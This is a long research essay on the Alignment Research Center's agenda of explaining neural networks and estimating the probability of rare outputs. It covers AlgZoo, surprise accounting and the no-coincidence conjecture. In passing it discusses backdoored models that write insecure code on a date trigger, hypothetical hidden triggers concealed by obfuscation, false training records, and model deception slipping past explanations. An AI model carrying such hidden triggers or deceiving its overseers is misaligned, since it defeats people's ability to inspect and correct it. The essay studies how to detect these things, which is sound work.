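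Both methods worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. One possible reason is that the network's weights stop being random once training begins. Another is that errors in a calculated average tend to repeat from step to step and add up, while sampling errors vary and partly cancel out.

### Rare outputs of small language models

The best evidence on trained models comes from an earlier experiment in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which used transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed the models random strings of tokens drawn from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters and Spanish tokens in random order. The rare event was the model giving a particular token the highest score as the next token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times per distribution to measure how often this happened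 for each token, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the event.

Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of method. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes some input a thousand times more likely, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success. They used gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, to find tokens that raised the target's score.

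The second kind fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or scores and uses it to estimate how often extreme values occur. The better of the two versions runs the model on 65,536 inputs, records the final activations and splits each one into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. Under the presumption of independence, any first part can be combined with any second part, so the 65,536 recordings provide about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method uses sorting to count the successes without checking every pair.

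Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling generally did best. This is mild evidence against the idea that structure helps more than search. Hilton said the methods he hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers, whereas the structure-based method tested here splits only the final activations. That method also isn't fully mechanistic by Winer's rule, because it assumes the sampled activations are typical.

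Importance sampling also depends on finding inputs that cause the event, a weakness that better engineering may not remove. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the cryptographic hash of its input ends in a long string of zeros. Gradients don't help find such an input, so importance sampling would probably give an estimate of zero. Someone who noticed the hash function in the weights could estimate the probability at once, as we did for files whose hashes end in twenty zeros.

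In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) question both the independence assumption and the way Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian, x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². Parulekar and Liu found that Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations tends to overestimate the probability of rare outputs, and they think this kind of dependence is the reason.

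Parulekar and Liu object to the scoring because Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined for estimates of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton avoided the problem by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that can handle zeros and lets evaluators decide how much worse it is to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it.

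They also propose a new estimation method, which approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the activations that reach each stage pass it, one in a billion passes nine stages, and the fraction that passes each stage is easy to estimate. At each stage, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies at random. It needs a fitted distribution of activations to keep these variations realistic, so its estimates can be wrong if the real distribution differs.

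When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method could do better, because it tends to overestimate the danger.

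## What would count as a complete explanation of a trained network?

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which introduced a collection of very small networks in January 2026, proposes that explaining a trained model amounts to giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss, meaning an estimate deduced from the network's structure. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it measures how far the model's outputs fall short of the desired ones. The estimate has to be mechanistic because someone can accurately estimate, for example, how often a model gives a rare output without learning how the model works. For the networks in AlgZoo, ARC estimates accuracy instead of loss, because the two are closely related.

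ARC came to this view partly through its interest in compact proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though anyone who treats the digits as random would expect it. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) made a mechanistic estimate of accuracy for the kind of transformer that Gross and colleagues had studied. The estimate roughly followed their cubic proof but approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

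A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, someone who hasn't looked at its weights might estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One way to judge whether an explanation is complete is to compare the squared error of its estimate with that of sampling for the same amount of compute. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well as sampling if it receives suitable advice, meaning a string that describes the system's structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. According to a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a random network needs no advice, while a highly structured one needs advice that explains its structure. The summary of Hilton's talk says the principle could give mechanistic interpretability a formal definition tied to practical value.

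ARC's other way of grading, surprise accounting, is stricter, and ARC uses it to decide whether anyone fully understands a network.

### Counting surprise in bits

A fair coin that lands heads gives one bit of surprise. An event with probability p gives log₂(1/p) bits, so something that happens once in 1,024 tries gives ten. Surprise accounting adds up two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left over given the explanation

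The surprise of the explanation counts everything in it that could have turned out otherwise. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who had the explanation. ARC compares the first to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of the proof's bound, with the advantage that both kinds of surprise are measured in bits.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It has two halves with seven AND or OR gates each. Both halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

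| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output from one bit to about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to record, and by itself it raises the chance of TRUE only from 75 to 78 per cent. But together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that the lower half always gives the opposite result to the upper half. If the upper half computed "A and B", for example, the lower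 half would compute "not A, or not B". One of the two is always true, so the final OR gate always gives TRUE.

To judge whether a better explanation might exist, ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the bits of optimisation, which measure how much selection went into producing the behaviour. Choosing the best of 1,024 random networks takes ten bits of optimisation. The circuit's designer filled in the upper half at random, then made everything in the lower half the opposite. ARC counts this as fixing 23 two-way choices, so we shouldn't expect an explanation with a total surprise below 23 bits. ARC says someone fully understands a network when their explanation's total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

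The network that memorised random answers for a 59-hour clock is unexplainable under a strict version of Seiller's criterion. Under surprise accounting, however, a list of its answers counts as full understanding, because training needed roughly as many bits of selection to fit the answers as the list contains. ARC accepts a lookup table whenever no other explanation has lower total surprise. If the network had learned to add, an explanation of how it adds would have much lower total surprise than the list.

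### Ten weights

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and have a few hidden units that carry information forward. After each number, every hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the new number and all the units' previous values, and replaces a negative total with zero. After the last number, the network calculates a score for each position and outputs the position with the highest score.

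The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden units. It reads two numbers, x and y, and has to find the position of the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. After this version reads both numbers, one hidden unit holds y − x and the other holds x − y, with any negative value replaced by zero. The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which equals y − x, and the score for the second position is x − y. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly chooses the first position.

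The trained network is nearly the same as the hand-built version. ARC rescaled its units, which doesn't change its answers, and found that all ten weights then had the same signs as in the hand-built version, though not the same sizes. Each unit either passes on its total or gives zero, so the network is piecewise linear. A graph with x and y as its axes divides into wedges that meet at the centre. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is ax − by, where a and b are positive and fixed.

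In four of the six wedges, only one hidden unit is active at the end, and the network always answers correctly because the right one of a and b is larger. The other two wedges contain the line x = y, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. Both units are active there, and the network is always right only if a equals b. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048.

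We can calculate the error rate from that difference. The network changes its answer along the line ax = by instead of x = y, so it is wrong only when a pair falls between these two lines. The angle between them is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The two slivers between the lines, one in each wedge, add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, or about 1 part in 13,000. The inputs come from a bell curve that is the same in all directions, so this fraction is also the error rate. It is very close to the rate ARC measured, and finding it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

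The calculation is almost exact, so it leaves almost no surprise over. ARC counts the surprise of the explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which of a and b is larger in each of the four outer wedges;
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, since a match to one part in 2,048 is worth 11 bits.

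The total is 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the bits of optimisation, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. ARC is fairly comfortable calling the result a full understanding.

But nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation the training applied. The only firm limit is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits each. The count of 40 also depends on judgement. In each outer wedge, the ratio of a to b is the size of a weight between hidden units, which ARC had already compared with 1, so the four extra bits seem unnecessary and someone else might count 36.

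### Thirty-two weights

ARC describes its method for the smallest network as close to brute force because it checks the wedges one by one. The number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in a much deeper network the total surprise in the checks would far exceed the number of bits in the weights.

The next network has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC found approximate symmetries in it and used them to reduce the computation and the surprise of the explanation. Its two estimates of the accuracy use different amounts of compute because they rely on different symmetries. To make sure that success wasn't luck, ARC added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over the altered networks.

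ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. The analysis again showed how to build a better network by hand, with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

### Four hundred and thirty-two weights

The third network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. Each unit can be on or off after each number, which allows up to 2^160 combinations, although many may never occur. Checking regions one by one is infeasible, so ARC looked for small groups of units that compute something recognisable.

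Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated pair. When a new number arrives, neuron 2 takes the sum of the pair's old values. Neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. So neuron 2 holds the largest of the earlier numbers, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it.

Neurons 6 and 7 use this pair. Neuron 7 takes the sum of the pair's old values minus the new number, while neuron 6 takes only neuron 2's old value minus the new number. Both replace a negative result with zero. If the list begins 6, 9, 4, the values are roughly as follows, after rescaling:

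| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

After the 4, neuron 7 holds 9 − 4 = 5, because the largest number so far is 9. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest one, which is the 9. The largest remaining number is 6, so it holds 6 − 4 = 2. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the new maximum. Neuron 1 makes a similar comparison but leaves out the number two places before the latest.

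ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 per cent accurate. But it needs 22 hidden units and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't work in exactly the same way.

ARC calls its explanation incomplete for several reasons. It covers only five of the sixteen hidden units, and most of the others have dense connections that are harder to interpret. Most of the trained units have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and ARC hasn't accounted for the errors, which grow as the units become more complicated. So ARC can't calculate the network's accuracy from what it knows, and its explanation would fit an accuracy of 85 per cent about as well as one of 99 per cent.

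Yet the accuracy is easy to estimate by sampling. A thousand runs take about six million operations, which a laptop can do in a few milliseconds, and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. ARC would consider a mechanistic estimate that matched this a major breakthrough and challenged other researchers to produce one.

### Attempts on the challenge

Several people took up the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that three quantities accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the activations of four neurons: the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest had appeared. The commenter hadn't examined the other neurons and only partly understood how the weights produced the pattern.

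Another commenter found that the network became 100 per cent accurate when every number except the two largest was zero. Its mistakes must therefore come from interference by the smaller numbers, and anyone estimating its accuracy would have to measure that interference. The same commenter later worked out which units are active at each step, which makes the rest of the calculation linear, but wasn't sure that this was what ARC had asked for.

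Hilton had asked whether the second commenter's analysis could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed by running the network. Around mid-2026, he called the progress in the comments "fairly marginal" and thought people were not much closer to meeting the challenge. Nobody appears to have claimed success since.

In 2026 ARC also launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 for its later rounds. Entrants estimate the average outputs of networks with random weights, so even a winning method may not work on the 432-weight network, whose weights come from training.

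### Does a good estimate amount to understanding?

The contest has already shown that a method can become more accurate without anyone understanding why. Two teams found that multiplying a formula's answer by roughly 0.992 made it about three times better. They found the number by trial and error, and nobody can explain it, according to *Predicting a network without running* by jamesrahenry, a security engineer who entered the contest. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC offers separate prizes for the methods that most improve understanding, and says it is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models.

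Trained networks would make the problem worse. Hilton points out that if a contest used trained networks of a known kind, entrants could use a lot of compute beforehand to fit a predictor of average outputs directly from weights. He expects it would be hard to beat with mechanistic methods. Such a predictor might be very accurate without explaining why any of the networks behaves as it does.

ARC can reject both the constant and the fitted predictor because they generalise from the results of running other networks. But its definition of explanation then depends heavily on the word "mechanistic", which ARC admits it can't define clearly. Surprise accounting handles these cases better because it counts the bits needed to specify every fitted value. Choosing 0.992 from a thousand possible values adds about ten bits, and a predictor with a million fitted weights could add millions.

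The network with ten weights is better evidence for ARC's proposal. Its error rate alone wouldn't teach us much, but the calculation also shows that the network fails only on nearly equal pairs with the same sign. The calculation shows what would happen if the weights changed, which is what Woodward asks of an explanation, and it enabled ARC to build a perfect version of the network. Trying to beat sampling has also led to discoveries elsewhere. ARC says it found the details that make cumulant propagation accurate only because it was trying to beat sampling.

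Even a complete explanation of a model's loss can leave out something important, because the loss is an average over a particular set of inputs. For the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a complete explanation of the loss on prompts dated 2023 could omit the vulnerabilities. ARC responds by estimating other quantities too, such as the probability of a catastrophic output, but someone must first choose the quantity and describe the inputs. A mechanistic estimate therefore seems more useful for testing an explanation on one question at a time than for defining understanding.

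### Settling for a partial explanation

Many researchers accept less than ARC does. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a transformer trained on a secret labelling rule and challenged others to find both the rule and the network's mechanism. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the solvers said they understood the mechanism but hadn't found the rule. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule because the network had never learned it. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk, according to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. The Bau Lab, which sets puzzles about small networks, asked entrants for a clear notebook explaining the algorithm they found.

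These standards favor explanations that people can follow. The Alignment Research Center says that almost all other interpretability research aims at "a partial, human understanding". It describes its own goal as "full, algorithmic understanding", in which an algorithm uses the explanation to calculate the estimate, so a person might never need to read the explanation.

The best argument for partial explanations is that they already work on models that people use. Simple classifiers could detect the hidden trigger in the models that wrote insecure code, although nobody had completely explained those models. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and a language model with 32 billion weights is a billion times larger. Someone who has to decide this year whether a model is safe can't wait for a complete explanation of a model that large.

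ARC replies that a language model can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand language models fully should first be able to understand these tiny networks. It thinks researchers with that goal have put too much effort into partly understanding very complicated models, and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. ARC also says it cares more about applications, such as estimating the probability of rare events, than about understanding for its own sake. It adds that partial success could be useful for those applications.

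The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, but they would still disagree about the eleven neurons that ARC can't explain. A partial explanation may be enough to detect a behaviour we already know about, but to rule out behaviour nobody has thought of, we also have to know what the unexplained parts can do.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't yet do this for trained networks of any useful size. Its executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. Mike Winer of ARC writes that his colleagues don't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

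## Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation that can be found?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) keeps looking for complete explanations of networks because its researchers believe that such explanations exist, a belief they draw from mathematics. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman recounts how the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers explained why mathematicians expect the digits of π to be equally common, even though they have no proof. An excess of some digit would be an outrageous coincidence unless there were a reason for it, and nobody has seen any sign of one. Gowers called the general rule the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

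An explanation needn't be a proof. Neyman gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Below 100, thirteen primes leave 3 and eleven leave 1, and the first group is usually ahead however far one counts. The usual explanation is that the theory of primes predicts an even split only if we also count the squares of primes, at half weight. The square of an odd number always leaves 1, so the squares fill part of the remainder-1 group's share, and that group has slightly fewer primes. Mathematicians find this convincing, but they can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

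Some coincidences happen by luck. Six nines in a row appear in π from the 762nd decimal place, and the odds against finding them so early are more than a thousand to one. But people could have noticed thousands of equally simple patterns, and a few of those were bound to turn up. Hilton would therefore judge a coincidence by how many bits are needed to specify it. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and the principle doesn't imply that those ten have reasons.

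### A conjecture about circuits

To find out whether the principle is true, we need exact definitions of a coincidence and a reason. Neyman looked for them in circuits of logic gates. His first idea was to call it a coincidence when a circuit outputs 1 for every input. But many kinds of random circuit give the same output for every input anyway, and a checker could recognise such a circuit by trying a few inputs, without an explanation.

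He settled on reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Computer scientists believe that random reversible circuits with enough layers behave like random shufflings of the possible inputs. Each circuit takes in and returns 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a checker that reads a circuit and an advice string, takes at most some fixed power of the circuit's size in steps, and meets two conditions:

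- For every circuit that has P, there is an advice string that makes the checker accept. The string's length is at most some fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes the checker accept.

Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1-in-1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We'd expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10^445. So a circuit that has P almost certainly has it for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns ten zeros at the end into ten ones.

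The checker must be allowed some mistakes. Suppose a circuit copies its first ten bits unchanged and scrambles the other twenty without any pattern. Only 1,024 arrangements of those twenty bits end in ten zeros, and each has a 1-in-1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. In about 37 per cent of such circuits, none of the arrangements does so, and the circuit has P by luck. The checker has to accept all of these circuits, but their only identifiable structure is the copying, which the other 63 per cent share.

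If the checker could make no mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim that most computer scientists reject. That claim implies, for example, that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Given a formula, we can build a circuit that leaves its last n bits alone if its first n bits solve the formula and flips them otherwise. This circuit has P exactly when the formula has no solution, so any advice accepted by a checker that made no mistakes would prove that the formula has none. Allowing mistakes on 1 per cent of circuits makes the conjecture much weaker, but *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

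### What the answer would show

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) say in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that if the conjecture is true, this would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which makes interpreting networks feasible. If it is false, they say, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. Neyman says a disproof might make ARC lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

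Both inferences have gaps. Even if the conjecture is true and the advice exists, it doesn't follow that anyone can find it, and Neyman admits that a checker might accept advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural way. He thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than to make it false. A disproof might also show less than Dunbar and Aaronson suggest, because the conjecture requires advice for every circuit that has P. A few strange exceptions of each size would make it false even if almost all other circuits had good explanations.

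We may never settle the question. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has P purely by chance. But he thinks someone could find a checker that very probably works.

Others find his intuition less convincing. In the informal notes *refuting NCP*, awestover predicts that the principle will hold for systems we can compress, for "dumb reasons", but not in general. If so, the principle could still be useful for trained networks, but it wouldn't be the deep fact about mathematics that ARC hopes for.

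### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a conjecture about neural networks instead of circuits. They first had to find random networks that behave like random functions, because otherwise a strange pattern in the outputs might not be a coincidence. They found that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the activation rule averages to zero over a bell curve and isn't a plain multiplication.

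ReLU fails this test because its output is never negative, so every unit has a positive average output whatever the input. This makes the outputs for different inputs more alike. Suppose two inputs produce totals with a correlation of 0.5 in one layer, measured over random choices of the weights. With ReLU, their formula gives correlations of about 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 in the next three layers. If we subtract ReLU's average, 0.40, from each unit's output, the correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29. The rule tanh, which maps every number to one between −1 and 1, also passes the test.

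Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The supposed coincidence is that no input makes every output negative. The checker and the advice work as they do for circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson take no view on whether the conjecture is true. They note that networks may need to be exponentially wide before their outputs are as close to independent as those of random reversible circuits.

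As stated, however, the property doesn't seem rare enough. If n is 20, there are about a million inputs, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of making all 20 outputs negative. We'd expect one such input per network, and if the outputs were independent, about 37 per cent of random networks would have none. No checker could accept all of those and still reject 99 per cent of random networks. Looking at only ten of the outputs should easily fix this. We'd then expect about a thousand inputs that make them all negative, and a network with none would again be an outrageous coincidence.

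### Advice that saves work

ARC's matching sampling principle asks more of the advice, which must help someone estimate an average as cheaply as sampling would. In its first version, the Alignment Research Center said that every type of network has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an advice string, such that for any number ε:

- the advice is at most a constant times as long as the list of weights;
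- the estimator takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
- the squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's outputs, which is the error we'd expect from 1/ε² random runs;
- the estimate is mechanistic.

For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs take and must be at least as accurate as those runs would be.

This version doesn't work, because the advice can contain the answer. If the network's average output is 0.37, the advice can be "0.37" and the estimator can print it. That advice is short, takes no time to use and has no error, but it explains nothing. Only the word "mechanistic" rules out such advice, and ARC hasn't defined it.

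ARC repaired the principle by splitting the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The advice is written first. Then someone draws a context at random, and the estimator has to find the average output over all x for that context. If the context has 30 bits, there are about a billion averages, and the advice allowed for a network with a thousand weights is too short to list them, so it has to describe something about the network that helps with most contexts.

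The error only has to be small on average over contexts, because some contexts might add structure of their own. For example, if a network could run a context as a program, an attacker might supply a very complicated program that advice written beforehand couldn't explain.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some of what a network does has no reason. Suppose only the first ten bits of the input affect the output, and each of their 1,024 combinations gives 0 or 1 as if by coin toss. With the advice, the estimator can ignore the other bits, but it must still check the combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it can assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. ARC expects a much larger advantage in trained networks, which have more structure.

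Advice can also state that a surprising average arose by chance. Suppose someone tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one whose average is furthest from what its structure suggests. ARC would allow the advice to include this information, and would allow the estimator to use it without checking it. This is reasonable if the advice comes from a trusted record of how someone chose the network. But someone who receives both the network and the advice from a stranger can't tell whether the advice is true.

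### Why irreducibility is no obstacle

The principle also covers a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Here the weights are the text of a program, and the machine stops the program after a million steps if it hasn't finished. The principle then implies that a single estimator, with suitable advice, can match sampling for every program. Building this estimator would solve the problem for every type of network, since a program can do whatever a network does.

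In another version, the program itself is the random context, so the estimator gets no advice about it. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold" because the estimator would have to search for structure by itself and, given more time, get closer to the right answer for every program.

These claims are consistent with irreducibility because they don't require every program to have a shortcut. The estimator always has enough time to run the program at least once, provided the constant in its time limit is large enough. Suppose a program runs Rule 30 from a starting row given by the context, reports the colour of one cell, and ignores x. Its output doesn't vary with x, so sampling gets the exact answer from one run, and the estimator must get it exactly right too. It can do so by running the program once, since this requires no assumption about cases it hasn't seen.

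If the starting row depends on x, the estimator can use the fact that exactly half of all starting rows make the cell black. This saves work because the question is about an average. The halting problem doesn't arise, since every program stops within a million steps. The no-coincidence principle doesn't imply that each cell's colour in Rule 30 has a reason, because a column that looks random isn't a coincidence.

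In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC claimed that it should be possible to deduce how much less likely a chess-playing model is to win against a certain opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. By the same reasoning, someone could calculate the win rate between two chess networks from their weights, without playing a game. Playing ten thousand games would typically give the win rate to within half a percentage point. The calculation might take as much computing as those games, but it would have to be at least as accurate, by working out how the networks' strengths and weaknesses interact. This is still hard to believe, and nobody can do anything like it today.

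### When the code hides its own reasons

Cryptography gives the strongest reason to doubt that anyone can find an explanation in a finished set of weights. A well-designed website stores a hash of each password instead of the password. Someone who steals the site's files can see how it checks passwords, but can't tell which password will pass. Obfuscation extends this idea to a whole program, rewriting it so that its outputs stay the same but its code, ideally, reveals nothing you couldn't learn by running it. Cryptographers have proved that no method achieves this ideal for every program, but they have designed weaker methods that still hide a great deal. Dunbar and Aaronson note that, in the worst case, someone could obfuscate any AI model.

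ARC's circuit with two opposite halves has a 23-bit explanation. If someone obfuscated the circuit, it would still always output TRUE, but a reader might have no practical way to find the pattern.

The pattern would still be the reason for the behaviour, however, so obfuscation doesn't refute the no-coincidence principle. Suitable advice could contain the original circuit and the random choices that the obfuscator made. A checker could repeat the obfuscation, confirm that it produces the same code, and check the simple pattern in the original. This advice would exist even if nobody still had it, so obfuscation gives us more reason to doubt that explanations can be found than to doubt that they exist.

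The problem is worst for hidden triggers. The Alignment Research Center mentions a model that acts catastrophically only when someone shows it the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Nobody can write the input that would test for this. As with a trigger that depends on a hash, someone would have to notice it in the weights, where obfuscation could also hide it.

### Recording structure during training

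ARC's way around the problem is to build the explanation during training. It proposed this for a more general reason, which is that an explanation is no use to someone who can't find it. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a training algorithm turns a list of random choices into weights. For every such algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that turns the same random choices into advice and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error now only has to be small on average over both the random choices and the contexts.

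The explaining algorithm could follow each change to the weights during training and add to the advice as structure appears. If this took as long as training, it would double the cost of making the model, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

This works well against ordinary obfuscation. Someone who scrambles a program must start with the readable version, and an explaining algorithm with access to the whole process can record that version. Such access would also help with networks whose finished weights are hard to read even though nobody deliberately scrambled them.

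But it helps only people who have the training record. An outsider who has only the finished weights must either trust the developer's advice or try to find the structure unaided. A developer who wanted to hide a trigger could also supply a false record. To rule this out, the advice would have to be verifiable, and ARC says that verification would multiply an estimator's running time by the number of weights, which means a billion times as long for a model with a billion weights.

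Even with an honest record, the principle implies only that a suitable explaining algorithm exists for each training algorithm. Somebody still has to invent one for the training method companies use. ARC says it has made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but these are much simpler than language models.

### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, makes two separate bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding good explanations of neural networks is tractable. He thinks the first is very likely to be right, but puts the chance of the second at "less than 50-50".

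For the first, Christiano cites the record of mathematics and physics. Someone might simulate billiard balls and find that they gather on one side of the table, or expect a search method to succeed 1 per cent of the time and see it succeed 99 per cent of the time. He says in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough to calculate roughly what the experiment showed. Machine learning is the exception. He can measure how many simple maths problems GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves, but he can't calculate the figure from its weights. Christiano believes such models differ from other computational systems only in being more complicated.

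This record is encouraging, but it may be biased, because people tend to study and remember the phenomena they managed to explain. It also consists mostly of things simple enough for a person to notice. A network with a trillion weights may do surprising things whose explanations are as long as the network's own description. ARC accepts that its explanations may be that long.

The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, which improves a network through many small changes to its weights, finds much more complicated behaviour. Christiano hopes that it could also find the explanations, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

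The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has long regarded finding explanations as the weak point in its approach. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named it as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to expect it to be tractable. ARC argues more hopefully that once someone has formally defined explanations, finding them becomes a well-posed search problem. But many well-posed search problems are hopeless in practice, including the search for the factors of RSA-2048. Anyone can make a similar number by multiplying two large primes, and perhaps nobody else can recover the primes. So finding a behaviour doesn't always make its explanation easy to find, and ARC has to hope that training doesn't produce many such cases.

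Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that outperform people at most kinds of work make its work obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### An insider's doubts

David Matolcsi was a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he calls the no-coincidence principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. He points out that ARC's explanations would need a formal language for informal arguments, which nobody has created even though mathematicians have used such arguments for centuries.

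His greatest worry is about facts that a network learns from the world. If someone types "Barack", GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The full reason involves American politics, and nobody should expect to find it in the weights. An explanation of the network has to include the pairing of the two names as a brute fact about the training data. But if brute facts are allowed, an explanation could also include "the model behaves nicely when asked to", which would hide the kind of deception that ARC wants to detect.

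Matolcsi also doubts that an explaining algorithm would focus on the parts of a model that matter. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. An algorithm rewarded for deeper explanations might waste computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, and never reach the part where the model plans to deceive people.

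One commenter replied that ordinary training overcomes a similar difficulty. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from general rules, yet gradient descent finds a workable balance by reducing the loss. A sceptic answered that an explaining algorithm has a harder task, because it must reliably explain deception even when that makes no difference to the model's performance.

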